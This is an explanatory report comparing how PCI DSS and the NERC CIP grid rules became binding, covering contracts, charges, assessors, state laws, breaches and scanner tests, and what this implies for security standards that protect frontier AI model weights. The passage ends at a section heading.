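# Industry-Written Security Standards That Became Binding: PCI DSS, NERC CIP and Frontier AI

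## When does a voluntary security standard become binding?

A security standard is a written set of requirements for protecting something valuable, such as card numbers, the control room of a power station or the files that make up an AI model. Any trade body can publish one, but to make it binding, the trade body needs a way to penalize companies that ignore it. Two industries found different ways to do this. Visa, Mastercard and the other payment card networks enforce the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) through contracts. The electricity industry wrote its own reliability rules for decades before Congress let a federal regulator make them mandatory, and those rules now include the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards on cyber and physical security. Developers of the most advanced AI models have begun to write down how they protect those models, but it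 is an open question whether a consortium of them could make a standard binding in either way.

The grid's history shows how much compliance depends on the power to punish. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry body that writes the grid's rules, worked on a voluntary basis for more than 30 years, according to a Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) explainer last updated in August 2023. Some companies did not fully follow the rules during that time, which *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) attributes to NERC's lack of legal authority to compel them. Congress provided that authority in 2005, after a huge blackout in 2003, and companies can now face penalties of more than $1 million per day for each violation.

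A standard is binding if someone else can impose a penalty or loss, under a contract or a law, on those who breach it. NERC's rule that owners of transmission lines must keep trees away from them is binding because NERC and FERC can fine owners who break it. In the contract route, a standard is written into agreements that companies need in order to do business. For example, a shop that wants to take card payments has to accept PCI DSS in its agreement with the bank that handles them. In the statutory route, a law provides for a regulator to approve and enforce an industry-written standard, as Congress did for NERC's rules. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, with or without a government regulator above it. NERC is one example, a non-profit corporation that can fine electricity companies under FERC's oversight.

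Bad publicity does not meet this definition. Mitch and colleagues count publicly naming offenders as a form of enforcement, and it can hurt them, but how much depends on whether customers care, and nobody has the right to collect a penalty. The security frameworks that several leading AI laboratories had published by 2025 do not meet the definition either. In them, the laboratories promised stronger safeguards as their models grew more capable, but Mitch and colleagues describe these promises as not legally binding.

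A standard can also stop being binding without any change to its text. The statute behind the federal security rules for chemical plants expired in 2023, and Mitch and colleagues note that the responsible agency has been unable to enforce the rules since then.

### What a compliance system needs

Mitch and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, compared American security regimes in fields from nuclear power to health records. They found that all of them had, to varying degrees, the four elements a compliance system needs: an authority, requirements, verification and enforcement. Where one of the four was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their security. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which design protects best, because little public data exists on how secure the covered companies are.

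To enforce a standard, an authority needs legal or contractual standing and enough staff. The US health department has long had the legal standing to enforce the law that protects patients' records, which covers more than a million health care providers, insurers and related organisations. But between 2010 and 2023, its investigative staff for that law shrank by 30 per cent, at one point to 60 people, while complaints and breaches multiplied.

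Requirements come in two main styles. A prescriptive requirement specifies what a company must do, such as build a fence, while an outcome-based one specifies what it must achieve, such as keeping intruders away from dangerous chemicals. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that holds such chemicals for research. A fence around an open campus would make little sense, and locks on particular doors would protect the chemicals better. Prescriptive rules also lead companies to tick the boxes and think no further. But an inspector can check a fence in a minute, whereas judging whether a site's own plan is good enough takes expertise and leaves room for argument.

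Most of the evidence on verification favours outside checks over self-assessment. The US Department of Defense at first let its contractors vouch for their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password, and that some protected sensitive government information poorly. The department has since moved many contractors to independent third-party assessment. Similarly, the first proactive audits in health care found widespread non-compliance among organisations that had until then mostly assessed themselves.

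Enforcement can mean a fine or the loss of something the company wants to keep, such as a licence, a government contract or access to a network. A private body with no statute behind it usually has to rely on the second, so it has power over companies only to the extent that they need what it can withdraw. These four elements make a workable test for the card industry and the grid, and then for frontier AI.

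### Why companies spend too little on security

Security standards may need to be binding because companies that bear only part of the losses from a break-in may buy too little security on their own. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance each year of a break-in that would cost it $50 million and cost people outside the company another $450 million. A security programme that removes the risk costs $12 million a year. The programme is worth only $5 million a year to the company (10 per cent of $50 million), so a manager who looks only at the company's accounts will reject it. Counting everyone's losses, it is worth $50 million a year, so rejecting it is a bad mistake.

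A binding standard changes the manager's calculation by adding a penalty for skipping the programme. If the penalty is more than $7 million and auditors catch every offender, buying the programme is cheaper. If auditors catch only one in four, the penalty has to exceed $28 million to have the same effect, so even a heavy fine can be too small when verification is weak.

Chemical plants are a standard example of how security failures can harm outsiders. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of such a plant, according to Mitch and colleagues, and its owner would bear only part of the losses from a chemical release. Owners therefore have too little incentive to spend on security, and competition weakens that incentive further. A company that believes its rivals are saving money on security has a reason to do the same. Mitch and colleagues see this pressure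 among AI developers, who may regard security as a cost that slows them down in a race. A common standard can ease the pressure if each company trusts that the others must meet it too.

In a shared network, some of the loss from a breach falls on the other members, who can do more about it than the neighbours of a chemical plant can. Brookings' *Interdependent Security* explains that once an attacker has reached one computer, the rest are easier to infect, so strict security on one machine may achieve little if the attacker has already come in through a poorly secured one. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, modelled identical companies in this position deciding whether to invest in protection. For a wide range of costs and risks, they found two stable outcomes, one in which every company invests and one in which none does. In both, no company gains by changing its own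 choice alone.

Suppose eleven companies like the invented one share a network, and protection costs each of them $3 million a year instead of $12 million. An unprotected company still has a 10 per cent chance of a direct break-in, and each unprotected partner adds a separate 10 per cent chance of a break-in through that partner. A company can lose its $50 million only once a year. If all ten partners have protection, buying it saves the eleventh company $5 million a year on average, well above the price. If none of them has it, the chance that no attacker gets in through a partner is only about 35 per cent (0.9 to the tenth power). Protection helps only in that case, so it is worth about $1.7 million, and the company does better without it. All eleven companies can therefore go unprotected even though each is choosing sensibly given what the others do.

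Now suppose ten members have protection and the eleventh, a small firm with little of its own to lose, does not. The small firm saves $3 million but adds $5 million to the expected loss of each of the other ten, or $50 million in total. The ten therefore have a strong reason to police the small firm, and if they control the network, they can refuse to connect it until it complies. Mitch and colleagues find this pattern behind both PCI DSS and the early grid rules, where industry groups set common standards without waiting for government. Government took the lead in the chemical and nuclear industries, where the people at risk are mostly outsiders with no membership to withdraw.

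### Model weights and the five security levels

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Its most valuable files are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a thief would want the weights most. Training takes enormous amounts of computing, data and expertise, and reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who copies the weights therefore gets the model without paying to train it, and can use it without the restrictions or monitoring that the developer applies to its customers. If the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the theft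 endangers the public as well as the developer. The developer also cannot recall the copies. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

Much of the loss from such a theft would fall on outsiders, so model weights are closer to the chemical plant than to the card network. Stealing one developer's weights also does not give a thief entry to another developer's computers. But where several companies have models of similar ability, a thief can go to the least protected of them, and the public gains little from the others' precautions. This gives the public a stronger reason to want a common standard than it gives careful developers to police a careless one, unless those developers expect a theft anywhere to bring blame or regulation on them all.

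RAND also defines five security levels that could form the basis of a standard for protecting weights. Each level is defined by the attackers that a system can probably stop. SL1 is enough against amateurs, SL2 stops most professionals looking for an easy target, and SL3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 withstands most standard operations by leading state hacking groups. SL5 is for the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

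For each level, RAND lists measures that a system would need at a minimum. An auditor could easily check some of them, such as two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Others, such as management's "promotion of a security mindset" at SL2, would be hard to pass or fail. The experts whom RAND consulted largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about capping how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The cap is meant to slow theft, since the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes and one terabyte takes about three months to transfer at one megabit per second. Supporters considered the cap very useful and thought it would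 cause little inconvenience. Opponents thought it ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

RAND called its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapted RAND's scale to the research know-how behind the models, which can leak in a short conversation. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has started writing requirements for SL5, the highest level. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as specially constructed buildings, new hardware and a network with no outside connection. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer,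 with a warning that being listed does not mean endorsement.

The draft contributes mainly to the requirements, one of the four elements. Under the draft, the developer designates which models need SL5 protection, and its own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the buildings. Laboratories also choose whether to pursue SL5, and Thiergart and colleagues want them to be able to reach it within six months of that decision.

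## How did the card brands make PCI DSS binding without a law?

Card brands, such as Visa and Mastercard, are the companies that run payment card networks. According to *The History of PCI Security*, by van Oosten, a research head in Verizon's security consulting business, online shopping in the late 1990s brought them more fraud and more software built to steal card numbers. The history repeats an estimate that two large brands recorded more than $750 million in online fraud losses between 1988 and 1999. Hardly anyone shopped online in 1988, so the figure probably includes other kinds of card fraud.

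The brands first responded separately. In 1999, several announced that they were developing security programmes for the businesses that handled their cards. Visa introduced two in 2000, the Cardholder Information Security Program (CISP) and the Account Information Security (AIS) programme. Mastercard had its Site Data Protection (SDP) Program, and Discover and JCB, a Japanese network, had their own programmes. A shop that took several kinds of card could therefore have to follow several sets of rules for the same tills and database.

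PCI DSS gave these programmes a common standard in 2004. Visa's *Security Standards* describes it as joint work with Mastercard, whereas van Oosten attributes version 1.0 to Visa and says the other brands contributed to later updates. Either way, the brands kept their own programmes and incorporated the new standard into them.

On 7 September 2006, American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council. According to its founding press release, *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006), the Council would maintain the standard and certify the firms that check compliance, so that all five brands would accept the same assessors. The release also describes the Council as an "advisory group" and leaves each brand responsible for its own compliance programme. The Council therefore writes the standard but cannot fine anyone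 for ignoring it, and several brands could enforce that same standard against a merchant.

The five founders own the Council in equal shares. Their representatives and those of later "strategic members" sit on the Executive Committee, which sets the Council's policy. Merchants, banks and equipment makers can join as participating organisations and comment on drafts. According to the PCI Security Standards Council, these participants also elect a Board of Advisors, which provides input and feedback. A supermarket chain can argue against a costly new requirement, but the brands do not need its consent to adopt one.

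### What the standard requires

PCI DSS has twelve basic requirements, most of them technical. Companies must protect their networks with firewalls, replace default passwords on equipment, encrypt card data that crosses public networks and keep anti-virus software up to date. They must limit electronic and physical access to card data. They must also log access, test their defences regularly and maintain a security policy.

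Some of the twelve requirements are prescriptive and others are closer to outcomes. In the wording that Visa lists, which predates version 4, one requirement is to "assign a unique ID to each person with computer access". An assessor can check that by comparing a list of accounts with a list of staff. Another is to "develop and maintain secure systems and applications", and two competent assessors could disagree about whether a company has done so. The full standard's detailed sub-requirements and testing procedures make such disagreement less likely.

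The Council released version 4.0 in March 2022, after what van Oosten calls the most extensive revision since 2004. Companies had until 31 March 2024 to move from version 3.2.1. In the presentation *PCI DSS v4.0 Part 3*, the Council's head of standards, Sutcliffe (2023), counts 53 new requirements for everyone and 11 more for service providers, which handle card data or payments for other companies. Thirteen of the new requirements applied from a company's first assessment under version 4.0, and the other 51 became mandatory on 31 March 2025. Sutcliffe ruled out changing the dates.

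Barr Advisory's *PCI DSS Future-Dated Controls* (2025) explains that those 51 requirements, which include longer passwords, were a response to phishing, online fraud and the skimming of card numbers. Two of them, 6.4.3 and 11.6.1, require online shops to control the scripts that run on their payment pages and to detect tampering with those pages. Companies asked for more help with these two in particular, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Coffee with the Council Podcast*. The Council issued guidance and revised one of the merchants' self-assessment questionnaires, but kept the deadline.

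The current version, 4.0.1, corrected errors and clarified some wording without adding or deleting a requirement (PCI Security Standards Council, *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*). From 3 June to 20 July 2026 the Council collected comments on whether to revise it again, and asked specifically about the effects of AI and mobile technology. The Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) mentions only a potential revision, but its *Request for Comments PCI Data Security Standard PCI DSS v4.0.1* announces the start of "the next iteration", so a new version looks likely. The Council had not announced one by 10 November 2026, when Malone (2026), in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Understanding PCI DSS Third-Party Service Providers*, reported new guidance on how the existing version applies to service providers.

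### From the brand to the shop

A shop that accepts Visa normally has a contract with an acquirer, not with Visa. The acquirer is the bank that handles the shop's card payments and is accountable to the card brands for the shop. Visa's rules govern the banks in its network, and Visa refers merchants to their acquirer agreements for further requirements. Visa's power over the shop therefore depends on its power over the acquirer.

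Banks accept a card brand's rulebook as a condition of joining its network. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires PCI DSS compliance from merchants, service providers and anyone else whom a member bank allows to store, transmit or process account data. An acquirer must tell its larger merchants what the programme requires and review their evidence of compliance. It must also report to Mastercard on the compliance status of merchants with more than a million transactions, by 31 March and 30 September each year. For smaller merchants, it must show that it has a programme for managing the risk.

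The acquirer then writes the same duties into its agreement with the merchant. One clause that Law Insider, a database of contracts, found in three processing agreements requires the merchant to comply with Visa's CISP, Mastercard's SDP and Discover's programme. It also makes the merchant responsible for showing that its agents comply, so a shop that hires a company to run its online checkout has to make sure that company meets the standard too. Mastercard also considers a service provider's registration complete only once the provider has proved compliance, and it can remove a provider that fails from its public list.

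Penalties pass along the same chain. Both rulebooks call them "assessments", but "charges" avoids confusion with security assessments. Under Visa's rules (Visa, 2024), Visa imposes its charges on the member bank, which owes them whether or not it recovers the money from a merchant. The bank may pass the cost on, but it must not tell the merchant that Visa imposed the charge on the merchant. A merchant that objects to the charge therefore formally has a dispute with its own bank.

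The charges grow the longer a bank takes to correct a violation. Under Visa's general schedule for its core rules, a confirmed violation costs the bank $1,000. If the bank misses the deadline for correcting it, Visa adds $25,000, then $50,000 after 30 days, $75,000 after 60, and so on. These amounts accumulate, so the bank owes $251,000 after 90 days and $526,000 after 150. Some programmes have their own schedules, and Visa can depart from the published amounts. If Visa considers a violation significant, it can charge between $50,000 and $1 million a month until the bank corrects it.

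A bank has 30 days to appeal to Visa, must bring new evidence and pays a $5,000 fee, which it gets back if it wins. Visa decides the appeal itself, and its decision is final within the network except in Chile, where an impartial third party can settle the matter. Mastercard likewise reserves sole discretion to interpret and enforce its programme. This makes enforcement quick and cheap for the brands, though some merchants have later fought the charges in court.

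The final sanction is removal from the network. Under Mastercard's rules, a merchant that does not comply can be terminated, and even its acquirer can lose its membership.

### An invented example

Suppose a sports retailer has sales of $150 million a year, $120 million of it by card. It handles 3 million Mastercard transactions a year. Its online shop keeps the three-digit security codes of customers' cards after each sale, which PCI DSS forbids, and rebuilding the shop would cost $300,000. The retailer and these figures are invented, but the charges below are the maximums in Mastercard's rules.

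The retailer cannot honestly certify that it complies, so its acquirer reports it to Mastercard as non-compliant. Mastercard charges the acquirer $25,000 for a first violation. The merchant agreement lets the acquirer deduct such charges from the card takings it pays the retailer each day, so the acquirer doesn't have to sue. If the retailer does nothing and Mastercard finds three more violations in the same calendar year, Mastercard charges a further $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000. The total of $375,000 is already more than the rebuild would cost.

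The acquirer has its own reasons to insist. If it earns 0.2 per cent on the retailer's card sales, the account brings in $240,000 a year, so it would lose $135,000 by absorbing the full $375,000 in charges. It will therefore pass the charges on, and if it doubts that the retailer can pay, it may close the account instead.

Closing the account would hurt the retailer far more than the charges. If half of its card sales disappeared because those customers would not pay another way, the retailer would lose $60 million in sales a year and, at a 10 per cent profit margin, $6 million in profit. That is 16 times the four charges combined and 20 times the cost of the rebuild. The brand may never have to close the account, since a manager who believes the threat will pay for the rebuild after the bank's first letter.

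### Who checks the merchants

Checking every shop in person would be too expensive, so the brands sort merchants by the number of transactions they handle. Mastercard has four levels, and its counts include transactions on Maestro, its debit card. If Visa places a merchant in one of its top three levels, Mastercard places it in at least that level too.

| Level | Transactions a year | Proof of compliance | Maximum charges, first to fourth violation in a year |
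|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Yearly assessment by a certified assessor | $25,000, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000 |
| 2 | More than 1 million, up to 6 million | Yearly questionnaire, in some cases with a certified assessor | $25,000, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000 |
| 3 | More than 20,000 online, up to 1 million online | Yearly questionnaire, which Mastercard does not require to see | $10,000, $20,000, $40,000, $80,000 |
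| 4 | All other merchants | Questionnaire optional | None listed |

The questionnaire is a self-assessment in which a merchant answers questions about each requirement that applies to it. The Council publishes different versions for different ways of taking cards. At Level 1, an assessor has to examine the company and write a report on compliance. The assessor can be a Qualified Security Assessor, who works for an outside firm that the Council has approved, or an Internal Security Assessor, who is a Council-certified employee of the merchant. Mastercard's rules therefore let even the largest merchants use their own staff, but large service providers must hire an outside assessor every year.

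Approved Scanning Vendors do a narrower job. They scan a company's internet-facing systems from the outside for known weaknesses, such as missing security updates. A scan is cheap to repeat, but it cannot show whether staff keep card numbers on paper.

A supermarket with 900,000 Mastercard sales a year, all in person, belongs in Level 4 because the Level 3 threshold counts only online sales. Level 4 merchants must comply with PCI DSS, but they do not have to prove it to Mastercard unless a law requires them to, and the table of charges does not list them. For many small shops, the brand's rules therefore have little force until there is a breach, though their acquirer may still ask for a questionnaire.

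After a breach, the acquirer must ensure that a detailed forensic investigation takes place. The Council runs a programme to approve investigators for this work. When they finish, Mastercard sends the acquirer a form, which must be returned within 30 days if the breached company is a merchant. On it, the acquirer names the investigator, the assessor and the scanning vendor, and gives a plan to close every gap. A merchant must show full compliance within 180 days of the end of the investigation, and a service provider within 90. Mastercard grants no extensions. It may also move a breached merchant of any size to Level 1, where the higher charges apply. Visa has its own post-breach rules, most recently *What To Do If Compromised* (2026), which took effect on 25 June 2026.

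The brands also reward some merchants by excusing them from checks. Under the February 2025 rules, a merchant could skip the yearly proof of compliance if, for example, at least 75 per cent of its transactions went through terminals that read chips. It also had to have gone three years without a breach, store no security codes or similar data, and test its breach response plan every year. An officer of the merchant certified all this in writing, and the acquirer was responsible for its accuracy. The merchant still had to comply with PCI DSS.

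Two months later, Mastercard's *Compliance and Validation Exemption Program* (2025) went further, exempting qualifying merchants from complying with PCI DSS as well as from proving that they comply. Among other conditions, their acquirer must supply them with a set of security tools. The Council had removed nothing from the standard, but Mastercard no longer required these merchants to follow it, which shows how much power the division of labour leaves with the brands. A merchant that also takes Visa would still have to satisfy Visa.

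### When states borrowed the standard

Contracts already bound most merchants to PCI DSS by the time American legislatures took an interest. The contracts offered less protection to issuers, the banks that give cards to customers. Issuers have to replace cards and refund fraudulent purchases after a breach, but they normally have no contract with the merchant that lost the data. Three states passed laws that drew on the standard, each in a different way.

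Minnesota's Plastic Card Security Act of 2007 wrote one PCI DSS rule into law. It forbids businesses to keep security codes, PIN data or the full contents of a card's magnetic stripe after a transaction has gone through, or for more than 48 hours afterward if it was a debit purchase made with a PIN. If a business breaks this rule and then suffers a breach, it must reimburse card issuers for reasonable costs such as replacing cards and notifying customers. The Act does not mention PCI DSS, and a merchant could fail to meet most of the standard's requirements without violating the Act.

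Nevada adopted the whole standard in a 2009 law. Since January 2010, businesses that accept cards in the state have had to comply with the current version of PCI DSS by the date the Council sets. A business that complies is not liable for damages from a breach unless gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused the breach. Because the law refers to the current version, the Council can change the legal duties of Nevada's merchants without a vote in the legislature, as it did with the requirements that took effect on 31 March 2025.

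Washington's 2010 law treats compliance with PCI DSS mainly as a defence. It covers payment processors and businesses that handle more than 6 million card transactions a year. If one of them causes a breach by failing to take reasonable care, it must reimburse issuers for the reasonable cost of replacing cards. It is exempt if it had encrypted the data, or if an assessment within the previous year had certified its compliance with PCI DSS. The law therefore gives large merchants a financial reason to get certified without requiring them to, but if assessors are too generous, merchants could avoid liability without meeting the standard.

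None of the three laws gave a regulator authority over the Council or required a state agency to approve the standard's text. PCI DSS remained a contractual standard in most places, and a few added some legal consequences.

### Why the contracts worked

The card brands could rely on contracts because merchants had almost no alternative. A shop can change banks, but any bank that offers it Visa has to apply Visa's rules, and the other large networks use the same standard. If there had been fifty small networks, a strict one might have lost shops to more lenient rivals. By agreeing on a common text, the founders of the PCI Security Standards Council also made it harder for merchants to use one brand's rules as leverage against another's. According to Council material, each founder includes PCI DSS in the technical requirements of its own programme.

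Card theft can also be traced to its source. When issuers see fraud on a batch of cards, they can check whether the customers had all used them at the same shop. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 cards show fraud in the same week and that one shop normally serves one cardholder in 500 in a month. By chance, about two of the 1,000 cards would have been used there in a month. If 900 were, the shop or its payment processor is almost certainly the source. The brand then knows which acquirer to contact and can send in investigators, even if the shop had noticed nothing. A thief who copies model weights and uses them quietly may leave no comparable evidence.

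The trail also helps correct for weak checks in advance. A merchant that falsely claims full compliance on its questionnaire may go undetected for years, but a large theft of card numbers is likely to expose it. That does little for cardholders whose numbers are already for sale, and some companies have been breached despite being certified.

Finally, the brands own the Council that writes the rules, but merchants and service providers pay for most of the new equipment, questionnaires and assessors. The burden on banks falls in between. Mastercard requires issuers and acquirers to comply with PCI DSS or with ISO/IEC 27001, an international security standard, but does not require them to prove it. Companies agree more easily on demanding rules that will mostly apply to others, and the brands gained from lower fraud and greater trust in cards. Merchants had little choice but to accept the terms,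 since refusing them meant refusing their customers' cards.

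## Where did PCI DSS fail?

Two of the largest card thefts in American history happened at companies that assessors had found compliant with PCI DSS. Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for merchants. In 2008, intruders planted software on its network to copy card data in transit, and they took more than 100 million card numbers. Heartland later agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards.

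The retailer Target lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013. Its assessor had certified it as compliant with PCI DSS that September, about two months before the theft began. The thieves entered the network with a password stolen from a contractor and then installed software on the tills. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) blames the breach on insecure practices in Target's internal networks.

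A certificate did not guarantee security, but two cases cannot show whether it made a breach less likely. Suppose 10,000 companies hold certificates and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious breach in any year. About ten of them will have a serious breach each year, even if the rate among uncertified companies is five times as high.

### Compliant until the breach

The card brands' main defence is that a company can pass its assessment and then stop complying. Visa said in 2009 that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach, and it took Heartland off its list of compliant service providers after the theft. Verizon, which sells PCI DSS assessments, wrote in a report quoted by Digital Transactions that an assessment proves only that a company could demonstrate compliance at that moment, for the sites and systems the assessor sampled.

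The brands' claim is hard to falsify, partly because the standard is so long. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) counts 252 detailed requirements in the version that expired in March 2024. If a company had a 99 per cent chance of meeting each one on a given day, independently of the others, it would meet all 252 on only about 8 per cent of days. An investigator who checks every requirement after a breach will therefore nearly always find a failing, whether or not the thieves used it.

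The claim is also close to circular for some requirements. If thieves break in through a flaw in a company's software, the break-in is itself evidence that the company failed the requirement to keep its applications secure. The investigator knows about the breach before starting work, and the brand decides whether to charge the acquirer. In a fairer test, investigators would examine breached and unbreached companies without knowing which were which, and would count only failings that could have let thieves in.

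Verizon's investigations provide the closest thing to such a comparison. According to figures from its 2018 report in eWEEK, only 8.4 per cent of companies with a confirmed card breach met the requirement to log and monitor access at the time. Among the companies that assessors examined in 2023, 60.3 per cent met it in full. The two samples cover different years and different kinds of company, and investigators may judge more strictly in hindsight. Still, the gap is wide, and a plausible reason is that a company that watches its logs can catch an intruder before any card data is stolen. This supports the card brands' view that breached companies tend to have weak security, though it does not help a bank that relied on last year's certificate.

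### What the scanners missed

To test the certificates, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with a working catalogue, shopping cart and checkout, connected it to a dummy payment system and planted 35 security flaws in it. No outside scan could detect six of the flaws because they concerned how the shop stored data, such as keeping customers' security codes. A scanner could in principle detect the other 29, and the Council's rules require a shop to fix 26 of those before it can pass.

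They then ordered scans from six commercial services, four of them on the Council's approved list. Each service first scanned the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers fixed only what the service told them to fix and ordered another scan, repeating this until the shop passed. All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws.

| Service | Price a year | On the Council's list | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
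|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | $804 | No | 7 | 25 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | $236 | No | 16 | 20 |

Scanners 1 and 4 have identical results because Scanner 4, which costs a sixth as much, runs on Scanner 1's equipment. None of the six services detected that the shop accepted login details over an unencrypted connection. They also missed both planted SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker type database commands into a login form. US prosecutors said Heartland's attackers had also used SQL injection.

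Sometimes a scanner detected a flaw and certified the shop anyway. All six detected that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, which should mean automatic failure, but only Scanners 2 and 5 required a fix. Rahaman and colleagues report in their results that five of the six services broke the Council's scanning guidelines, but write in their abstract that all six did.

To see whether real shops had similar problems, the researchers wrote a lighter scanner and ran it on 1,203 websites that took card payments. It made only 17 of the 29 checks, because the others might have disrupted a working business. It found at least one violation on 94 per cent of the sites. On 86 per cent, it found at least one that should have stopped the shop from passing, and 43 per cent had two or more of these.

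Rahaman and colleagues could not confirm that the shops behind the 86 per cent figure had passed a scan, but assumed that most had, since banks require one. The most common serious failing, on 63 per cent of the sites, was loading external scripts without checking them for tampering. The Council's explicit rules on payment-page scripts became mandatory only in 2025, so a more lenient reader of the earlier standard might not count this failing. But 169 of the sites, or 14 per cent, did not redirect visitors to an encrypted connection, and 59 left a database port open to the internet. These are basic mistakes that an outside scan can detect cheaply.

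The scanning companies have a partial defence. Some flaws are hard to find from outside, and each service sent the test shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Four general website scanners did little better on the flaws that the card industry's scanners had missed. Stricter scanning also produces false alarms. Scanner 2 mistook the shop's currency menu for an injection flaw, and the researchers had to rewrite working code to pass. When they shared their results with the Council, it agreed that testing live shops without disrupting them is difficult. These difficulties don't explain why four services detected an open database and still let the shop pass.

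On-site assessments may be more thorough. Rahaman and colleagues did not test them, and most online shops are too small to need one.

### Who pays the assessor

A shop chooses and pays the company that scans it. In the test, Scanner 2 charged $2,190 a year and required 21 fixes, while Scanner 5 charged $250 and required far fewer. A shop owner who only wanted the certificate would choose Scanner 5, and a scanning company that became stricter might lose such customers to its rivals.

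On-site assessors have the same conflict of interest, with more money at stake. As a hypothetical example, suppose an assessor earns $50,000 a year for checking a retailer and another $150,000 for advising it on security. If a failing report had a 50% chance of making the retailer leave, writing one would cost the assessor $100,000 a year on average. If a lenient report had a 1 in 100 chance of being exposed by a breach and costing the assessor $5 million, leniency would cost only $50,000 on average, so the assessor would lose money by being strict.

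In March 2016, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began studying these assessments. It ordered nine assessment companies, including PricewaterhouseCoopers, Mandiant and Verizon's assessment business, to describe how they work with the companies they assess and to hand over sample reports (FTC, 2016). The orders also covered bidding and staffing (Data Protection Report, 2016) and how the companies handle conflicts between assessments and other services (Veltsos, 2016). Each company had 45 days to reply.

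The commissioners voted 4–0 to approve the orders. The agency uses orders of this kind to gather information, not to allege wrongdoing, so they are evidence only that it was concerned.

The FTC also asked what share of clients each assessor found compliant, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A high share could mean that assessors are lenient, or that they give clients time to fix problems before signing the final report. Defenders can also point out that companies pay their own financial auditors, and that the Council can withdraw an assessor's approval. But the threat of withdrawal works only if the Council finds out about bad assessments, and a breach may be the first sign.

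### Lapses between assessments

Verizon's figures come from interim assessments, which take place some months before the final one, so they show how many companies keep their controls in place during the year and how many restore them just in time for the final assessment. Nearly all the companies had passed a previous assessment. Full compliance means that every applicable control was in place, and the control gap is the average share of controls that were missing.

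| Year | Fully compliant (%) | Control gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4 | 6.8 |
| 2016 | 55.4 | 5.8 |
| 2017 | 52.2 | 7.2 |
| 2018 | 36.7 | 7.2 |
| 2019 | 27.9 | 7.7 |
| 2020 | 43.4 | 4.0 |
| 2021 | 38.9 | 5.9 |
| 2022 | 32.4 | 3.2 |
| 2023 | 14.3 | 4.5 |

The share of companies that complied with PCI DSS rose from 11.1 per cent in Verizon's 2014 report to 20 per cent in the next one, according to Digital Transactions. It peaked at just over half in 2016 and had fallen to one in seven by 2023. Verizon suggests that the work of moving to version 4.0 contributed to the latest fall.

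The recent samples are too small to measure compliance precisely. In 2018, Verizon was adding about 400 assessment reports a year to its database, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. The totals in the 2024 report imply only about 35 reports for 2022 and 65 for 2023. The fall from 32.4 to 14.3 per cent is therefore based on about eleven fully compliant companies in 2022 and nine in 2023. Even if Verizon had drawn the 2023 sample at random, the margin of error would be roughly nine percentage points either way.

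The reports came from clients of six assessment firms, one of which is Verizon, rather than from a random sample, and Verizon does not know what share of the world's assessments they represent. Companies that pay for an interim check may be unusually careful, or they may already expect trouble, so the sample could overstate or understate compliance. Verizon also sells help with compliance, so it benefits when companies believe that compliance is difficult. The long series is good evidence that lapses are common, but the 14.3 per cent figure is a weak estimate of how common they were in 2023.

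Defenders of the standard can point out that the average company had more than 95 per cent of its controls in place in 2023, and that a single missing document is enough to make a company non-compliant. But some of the gaps were serious. Regular vulnerability scanning was the weakest area, with 38.5 per cent of companies falling short. A thief may need only one unpatched server, which a missed scan would leave undiscovered.

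When compliance fell in 2017, the PCI Security Standards Council's chief technology officer replied that the standards protect card data if companies implement and maintain them properly. He added that the Council leaves enforcement to the card brands and acquirers. But they may have nothing to act on if a company fails in June and passes in December.

### Fights over the charges

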